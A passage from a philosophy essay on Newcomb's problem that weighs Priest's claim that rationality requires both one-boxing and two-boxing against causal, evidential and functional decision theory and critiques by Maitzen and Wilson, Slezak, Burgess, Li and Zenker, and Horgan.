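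Whichever button you have in mind, pressing it with your right hand gets you $5 more than pressing it with your left. Yet people who use their right hand average $15 and people who use their left average $50, and Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand. They see two differences between this reasoning and the similar-sounding case for one-boxing. The most that anyone facing the buttons can win is $105, so better opportunities don't explain why people who use their left hand win more. And someone using their right hand can't confidently settle on a button, because deciding to press the white one is evidence that the money is attached to the black one.

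Spencer and Wells base their argument on the principle that you ought to choose an option if you can know it would in fact get you the most and deciding on it wouldn't undermine that knowledge. Taking both of Newcomb's boxes meets these conditions, because you can know that it would get you more, and you would still know this after deciding to take both.

A one-boxer can resist by denying that the objectively best option is the one that would in fact get you the most. Arif Ahmed, a one-boxer, suggested to Spencer and Wells that we should judge an option by how much you would expect to get from it if you knew everything your choice gives you no evidence about. They reply with a choice between an envelope containing $40 and two boxes, one of which contains $100, where a predictor has tried to put the $100 in whichever box you won't take. Suppose the $100 is in box A. Surely box A is objectively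 the best choice, but Ahmed's standard favours the envelope. This reply is persuasive about the meaning of "objectively", but less persuasive against someone who doubts that what is objectively best in this sense should guide your choice when a predictor is involved.

### Functional decision theory

Under functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is run or modelled. Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly because computer programs are likely to face choices like Newcomb's, since they are easier to copy than people and often easier to predict.

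Yudkowsky and Soares explain functional decision theory (FDT) with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 because they compute the same function. A predictor who models your reasoning accurately is like the second calculator. To apply FDT, you imagine that your decision procedure outputs "one box" and let everything that depends on this output change with it, including your act and the prediction. You then do the same for "both boxes" and choose the output with the better expected result. Under causal decision theory, you imagine changing only your physical act, which leaves the prediction as it was.

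If your decision procedure outputs "one box", the box is 99% likely to be full and the expected result is $990,000. If it outputs "both boxes", the expected result is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories disagree about the lesion case. Whether you get cancer doesn't depend on your decision procedure's output, so FDT permits smoking. When both boxes are transparent and you can see the million, FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, provided that the predictor filled the box because it expected you to do so. EDT and CDT both recommend taking all the money.

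Like EDT, FDT rejects the half of Priest's argument that concludes that you should take both boxes. On this theory, x depends on what your decision procedure outputs, so you can't hold it fixed when comparing the choices. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the complaint about unequal opportunities. The predictor rewards people for the choice they will make, however they arrive at it, so anyone can qualify by predictably taking one box, whereas nobody can get blue eyes by choosing differently. But this reply assumes that the predictor models your reasoning, which Priest's story doesn't specify. If the predictor instead relies on a feature of your brain or history that is only correlated with one-boxing, the prediction looks more like the lesion, and FDT's case for one-boxing is much weaker.

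A serious objection to FDT is that it requires reasoning from impossibilities. If your procedure outputs "one box" in this situation, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, you must therefore ask what would be the case if a mathematical truth were false, and there is no accepted theory of how to answer such questions. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT also requires answers only to narrow questions about how a prediction would differ if your procedure had a different output.

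This shows that people can reason this way, but not what makes one answer correct. FDT's calculation starts from a diagram of what depends on your procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody yet knows how to derive such a diagram from observation. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist refuses to count the link between your procedure and the prediction. We can use FDT to work out what follows if we count it, but the theory doesn't give her an independent reason to do so.

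### Whether any theory refutes Priest

Priest agrees with EDT and FDT that you ought to take one box, and with CDT that you ought to take both. He disagrees only with the further claim that nothing else is required. Each theory includes this claim, because it counts an act as rational if and only if no alternative has a higher value by the theory's own measure. But the "only if" needs a separate argument, because the calculations assume it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes a related complaint about the philosopher James Joyce, who wrote that he was "convinced" that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem but gave no formal motivation.

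To refute Priest, a theory would need to explain, without presupposing its own rule, why the other requirement only seems to bind. Causalists have made more progress here. They can say that one-boxing looks rational because we mistake the results of good opportunities for the results of good choices. We can recognise this mistake in the case of the blue-eyed people without first accepting CDT. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* offers a psychological explanation. Most participants in its first study were one-boxers, but most in its second were two-boxers, and the paper suggests that this is because the second study controlled better for the belief that a choice can affect the past.

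Belief in backwards causation may explain why many people feel drawn to one box, but Priest's argument doesn't rely on it. His argument treats your choice as a sign of what the predictor did, so an evidentialist who knows the past is fixed won't think this explanation undermines her reason. Unequal opportunity is a better candidate for explaining her reason away, since it addresses the one-boxer's actual evidence. But it discredits only the argument that one-boxers end up richer, and a one-boxer may have always thought that the good news her choice gives her was reason enough to take one box.

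One-boxers can also explain the appeal of two-boxing. In everyday life, our acts are usually correlated with outcomes because the acts cause the outcomes, and Yudkowsky and Soares show that all three theories agree in such cases. We might therefore trust causal reasoning out of habit, even in a case where it fails. But a causalist can explain our trust in evidential reasoning the same way, so this explanation favours neither side.

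None of the three theories refutes Priest's conclusion, but that does little to support it. *Richness and rationality* holds that the argument from riches leads only to deadlock, and this view does not imply that there is a dilemma. Priest still needs a principle that makes both requirements binding, and the one he offers is doubtful.

Few philosophers seem inclined to accept both answers. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, 1,071 people answered the question about Newcomb's problem, and another 714 skipped it or said they didn't know the subject well enough. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% of those who answered favoured two boxes, 31.2% favoured one, and 30.8% gave some other response. The figures total slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer, but only about 0.5% did. Some of the 30.8% may believe the problem is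 a dilemma, but that figure doesn't measure support for Priest, since someone can decline to pick an answer without thinking that rationality requires both.

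## Is the problem well posed, and can rational standards conflict?

Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists disagree about which choice is right in Newcomb's problem, but they all think that one of the two is. Defenders of no-box views deny this. Priest thinks the answer is overdetermined, meaning that rationality requires one-boxing and also requires two-boxing. Others think it is underdetermined, meaning that nothing in the problem settles what to do. Maitzen and Wilson (2003) draw this distinction in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* and defend an extreme form of underdetermination. Isaac Levi had blamed the puzzle on missing details about the choice, which leaves open that we understand the story as far as it goes, but Maitzen and Wilson think that nobody can understand it at all.

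Priest has to resist both forms of underdetermination. His argument fails if the story makes no sense. If it merely omits something, we may need to fill the gap before we can derive either requirement, and different ways of filling it may support different choices.

### An endless description

Maitzen and Wilson begin with someone who sees the two boxes but has no belief that a prediction determined what the opaque one contains. She should obviously take both, since she has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. But she doesn't face Newcomb's problem, because a chooser in that problem believes a predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take.

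They then ask in which circumstances she will take that number of boxes. We have just seen that the choice is trivial if she has no belief about a prediction, so these must be circumstances in which she believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take. This answer ends with the same words, "how many boxes she will take", so the same question arises. Every further answer makes the description longer without completing it.

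One could stop the regress by replacing those words with a number. If she believes that the predictor has forecast two boxes, then she believes that the opaque box is empty, and she will take both. But that makes two-boxing trivially correct, and even people who favour two boxes don't think the answer is trivial. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that a description of Newcomb's problem must be infinitely long, and that nobody can understand it.

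They mistakenly assume that we must describe the circumstances of a choice in full before we can refer to the choice. Suppose a friend hands you a sealed envelope on which she has written, "Inside is my prediction of whether you will open this envelope." Your beliefs about the inscription are part of the circumstances of your choice, so we could start the same regress here. Yet you understand the inscription, and if you open the envelope you can see whether she was right. You can also believe that someone has predicted a number without believing anything about which number it is, so "how many boxes she will take" doesn't have to mean "two" or expand into something longer.

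Maitzen and Wilson consider an objector who drops prediction from the story and keeps only the probabilities, so that the opaque box is probably full if you take it alone and probably empty if you take both. They reply that, by the standard definition, the probability that the box is full given that you take it alone is the probability of both, divided by the probability that you take it alone. If you are certain not to take it alone, you would be dividing by zero. They argue that a rational chooser will be certain not to take only the opaque box unless she already accepts the conditional probabilities, and that she can't accept those unless she has already given one-boxing some chance. But someone who hasn't made up her mind can give both options some chance from the start, without first proving that she is entitled to.

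They make a similar case against the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which would also affect Priest's two-button example. They say that a rational player cooperates only if she believes her opponent will. Your payoff therefore depends on what your opponent believes about you, including what she thinks you believe about her, and so on without end. They exempt repeated games, in which a player can sensibly start by cooperating and then copy her opponent's last move, whatever she believes about her opponent. But even in a single game, you can know that your payoff depends on which button the other person presses without tracing everything her choice depends on, just as people know that the price of bread depends on the harvest though few could say what the harvest depends on.

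### Slezak's game against oneself

Maitzen and Wilson compare Newcomb's problem with the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which is arguably meaningless although every word in it is clear. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, accepts the comparison but rejects the lesson they draw from it. He says the liar sentence causes trouble because it is meaningful and appears to be both true and false. He thinks Newcomb's problem is also intelligible and paradoxical, and that the regress is a symptom of hidden self-reference.

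His diagnosis builds on the link with the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had described that game as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Slezak considers prisoners who are exact duplicates. In Newcomb's problem, he argues, the predictor takes the place of the duplicate, so you are really playing against yourself. When you try to work out what the predictor did, you think about his reasoning, which was about yours. Slezak puts the resulting paradox into two statements:

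1. I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts.
2. The predictor predicts whatever I choose.

It follows that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose, which is impossible in much the way that the liar sentence is.

The contradiction is real, but the first statement isn't part of Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer hopes the predictor has foreseen her choice, and a two-boxer expects he has foreseen hers. Nobody has a reason to do the opposite of what he predicted, because if he predicted two boxes, doing the opposite means taking only the empty box and getting nothing. The second statement is also too strong. Slezak's own predictor is right 95% of the time, so the statement is false for one choice in twenty.

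A game that Haim Gaifman described in 1983 is much closer to the liar paradox. Li and Zenker (2021), in *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, retell it as a puzzle similar to Newcomb's but without a mysterious predictor. Adam is playing checkers for $100, and his opponent has promised him another $1,000 if he plays irrationally. Losing on purpose looks irrational. But if it wins him $1,000 at a cost of $100, it is rational, and then it doesn't earn the bonus. If he therefore plays to win, that looks irrational, so it should earn the bonus, which makes it rational too. Adam's bonus depends on whether his choice is rational, whereas Newcomb's predictor predicts only how many boxes you take, which we can establish without settling what is rational.

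In *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, Gaifman (1999) proposes a rule against cycles in reasoning about choices, modelled on the restrictions that Bertrand Russell and others used against logical paradoxes. The rule supports some existing maxims about predicting your own choices, such as Levi's maxim that while you are deliberating, you can't coherently assign unconditional probabilities to what you will do. Levi's maxim doesn't undermine Priest's main argument, which relies only on what you get if you choose one way or the other. Priest's reply to Yi is more vulnerable to it, because that reply involves already knowing that you won't take the empty box alone.

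Slezak also adopts a comparison by Richard Jeffrey, who at first accepted Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem but later changed his mind. Jeffrey likened such problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase on which you climb continuously and arrive back where you started. Nobody could build that staircase, but a Newcomb problem is possible because it needs only a mediocre predictor, such as a friend who guesses right 60% of the time. That accuracy is well above the level at which evidential decision theory starts to favour one box, so evidential and causal decision theorists would still disagree. This defence is of limited use to Priest, because his principle of choice, as he states it, doesn't cover merely probable outcomes.

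Slezak himself proposes a way to stage the problem. Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to act. He would connect them to a computer that credits the opaque box with a million dollars or nothing before the subject consciously chooses. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, Slezak (2013) calls such an experiment easily realisable and expects it to confirm his analysis. But if the signal does reveal which choice is coming, the experiment would show that the story can come true, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is incoherent. A two-boxer could also object that the brain activity is the beginning of the choice. The choice would then cause the box to be full or empty, and she would happily take one box.

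### Whether Priest belongs with Slezak

Slezak (2006), in *Demons, Deceivers And Liars*, lists Priest with Maitzen and Wilson among those who deny that there is a right choice "since the problem is ill-formed or incoherent in some way". Priest does deny that there is a single right choice, but not for that reason. In his 2006 restatement, he says that when you face a rational dilemma, you can't do everything you ought to and you lose whichever way you choose. He adds "C'est la vie", which suggests that he thinks people could actually face such a dilemma. His dilemma also doesn't depend on hidden self-reference, since he introduced Newcomb's problem to avoid self-referential examples.

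The incompatible requirements in Newcomb's problem follow from the story only when it is combined with Priest's principle of rational choice, so someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can give up the principle and keep the story. This is an objection to one possible defence of Slezak's grouping, that a story with incompatible requirements must be incoherent, whatever Priest thinks of it.

### Burgess on evidence and intention

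In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) defends the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Priest. Priest should welcome a defence of the problem's legitimacy, but he and Burgess disagree about whether the problem has a single answer. Burgess had argued since 2004 that you should take both boxes.

Burgess treats the problem as one of common causes. Your brain state at the time of the prediction leads both to the prediction and, later, to your choice. The choice and the prediction are therefore correlated although neither causes the other, like smoking and cancer in the lesion case. Slezak objects that the predictor must be reading either an earlier brain state, which you could depart from and so fool him, or the decision itself, which would then have to act backwards in time. But the predictor can read an earlier state and still be right almost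 every time, provided that state almost always leads to the same decision.

The 1987 paper *Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems* raises a different difficulty. It compares common-cause cases to a story in which the predictor makes her forecast come true by interfering with your decision, and argues that neither is equivalent to the standard problem, in which she really predicts the decision. If that is right, Burgess is no longer discussing the standard problem. The comparison is fair for a gene that forces people to smoke, but less so for a brain state that leads to a choice through the chooser's own reasoning.

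Burgess objects that the argument for one-boxing relies on conditional evidence. When you reason that you will almost certainly find a million dollars if you take only the opaque box, you rely on evidence that you will have only if you do so, and that you don't have while you are deliberating. Burgess thinks you should base your expectations on the evidence you already have, and two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead, as it does in causal decision theory.

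This bears on the half of Priest's argument that favours one box. There he supposes that you take only the opaque box and infers that the predictor put $100 in it. Burgess shows only that this inference relies on evidence you don't yet have, not that it is mistaken. Priest could reply that we plan with hypothetical evidence all the time. Before I turn the key in my car, I have no evidence that the engine is running, but I reasonably expect to have it once I do. Burgess can answer that turning the key starts the engine, whereas taking one box doesn't fill it. That is a good answer, but it is the causal decision theorist's answer, and Priest will want an independent reason to accept it.

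Burgess finds such a reason in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you had the intention, you will have the money by morning, and you may keep it whether or not you drink. You have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but, when the afternoon comes, no reason to drink it. Burgess sees the same pattern in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor gathers his information, you have a reason to commit to one-boxing, because your commitment may lead him to fill the box. Afterwards, you have no reason to take only one box.

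This comparison is the part of Burgess's account that counts most against Priest, because it explains why one-boxing seems rational without granting that it is. We may be mistaking a reason to be committed to an act for a reason to perform it. But the cases differ in the evidence your act provides, which matters to a one-boxer. By the afternoon you can check your bank balance, so drinking the toxin would give you no new evidence about whether you have been paid. In Newcomb's problem you can't see into the box, and your choice is still excellent evidence of what it holds.

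The toxin puzzle may also contain a conflict. If people can't intend to do what they know they won't do, a rational person who foresees that she won't drink the toxin can't form the intention to drink it, even though she has good reason to form it. But this conflict is between an intention at midnight and an act the next day, while Priest's is between two acts you could perform now.

### One story or two

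Wolpert and Benford (2013) argue that one-boxers and two-boxers assume different probabilistic relations between the choice and the prediction, and that the story is open to both. Li and Zenker develop this idea and conclude that there is no dilemma once we decide which relation holds. Let q be the probability that you take only the opaque box, and let f be the probability that the predictor has forecast this. According to Li and Zenker, a one-boxer assumes that the forecast matches her choice, while a two-boxer assumes that f stays the same whatever she does. With a perfect predictor, they expect:

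- One-boxer's assumption: $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q)
- Two-boxer's assumption: $1,000,000 × f + $1,000 × (1 − q)

The first sum is largest when q is 1, so you should take one box. The second is largest when q is 0, so you should take both. The assumptions contradict each other, because an accurate forecast can't be probabilistically independent of the choice. Li and Zenker think the dilemma appears only if we make both assumptions at once.

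This would be a neat solution if two-boxers did assume that the choice and the forecast are probabilistically independent. Most of them don't. They expect an empty box, and deny only that their choice influences the forecast. We can test the proposal by filling in everything Li and Zenker say is missing. Suppose that a brain scan produces the forecast, that nothing you do afterwards affects it, that half of all choosers take one box, and that the scan is right 99% of the time about either kind of chooser. The results for every thousand people are:

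| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Took only the opaque box | 495 | 5 |
| Took both boxes | 5 | 495 |

One-boxers and two-boxers can accept all four numbers and the whole causal story and still disagree. Evidential decision theorists will compare the two rows and favour one box, while causal decision theorists will start from the overall 50% chance that the box is full and favour two. They disagree about which probabilities should guide a choice, and no further fact about the predictor will settle that.

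Li and Zenker's diagnosis fits Priest's argument better than it fits the wider debate, because Priest treats the sum in the opaque box as fixed when he argues for taking both boxes and lets it vary with your choice when he argues for taking only one.

### Horgan's conflicting standards

Horgan, in *Essays on Paradoxes*, holds that Newcomb's problem arises because the ordinary concept of practical rationality includes standards that can conflict directly. If so, the arguments for taking one box and for taking both may each apply a standard that is part of what we mean by "rational", and we don't have to find a flaw in either argument or in the story. This would also explain why intelligent people still disagree about the boxes after hearing all the arguments.

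Horgan's view resembles Priest's, but it starts from several standards rather than a single principle. Horgan can therefore accept every objection to Priest's principle and still maintain that there is a conflict. But his claim is also weaker, because two standards can conflict even if one should prevail or neither yields a requirement in that case. Priest needs both requirements to remain in force, all things considered.

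Christensen prefers less paradoxical cases to Newcomb's problem, and one of them shows how standards can conflict while one response is still best. Aisha, a pilot, correctly deduces a conclusion from two things her copilot has told her. She then notices that she is flying high enough that lack of oxygen could impair her reasoning without her feeling it. Her copilot, an expert logician wearing an oxygen mask, tells her that the conclusion doesn't follow. If she stays confident, she ignores strong evidence that she can't trust her reasoning, but if she doesn't, she doubts something that follows from claims she firmly believes. Christensen thinks that she should lose confidence, but that her beliefs would still be imperfect if she did.

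Someone could say the same about Newcomb's problem, perhaps that you should take both boxes even though doing so falls short of a genuine standard. That would fit Horgan's description without making the problem a rational dilemma in Priest's sense. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) describe the shortfall differently, saying that a person who misses out whichever way she chooses is absurd rather than irrational.

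If the ordinary concept of rationality contains conflicting standards, we could also replace it with two concepts. Christensen discusses philosophers who treat cases like Aisha's this way, distinguishing kinds of norm so that no single notion of rationality includes incompatible requirements. We could similarly call two-boxing causally rational and one-boxing evidentially rational. This removes the conflict within each concept, but you still have to decide how many boxes to take. To get from Horgan's view to his own, Priest would have to show that neither standard has priority in that decision, which doesn't follow from our using the word "rational" for both.
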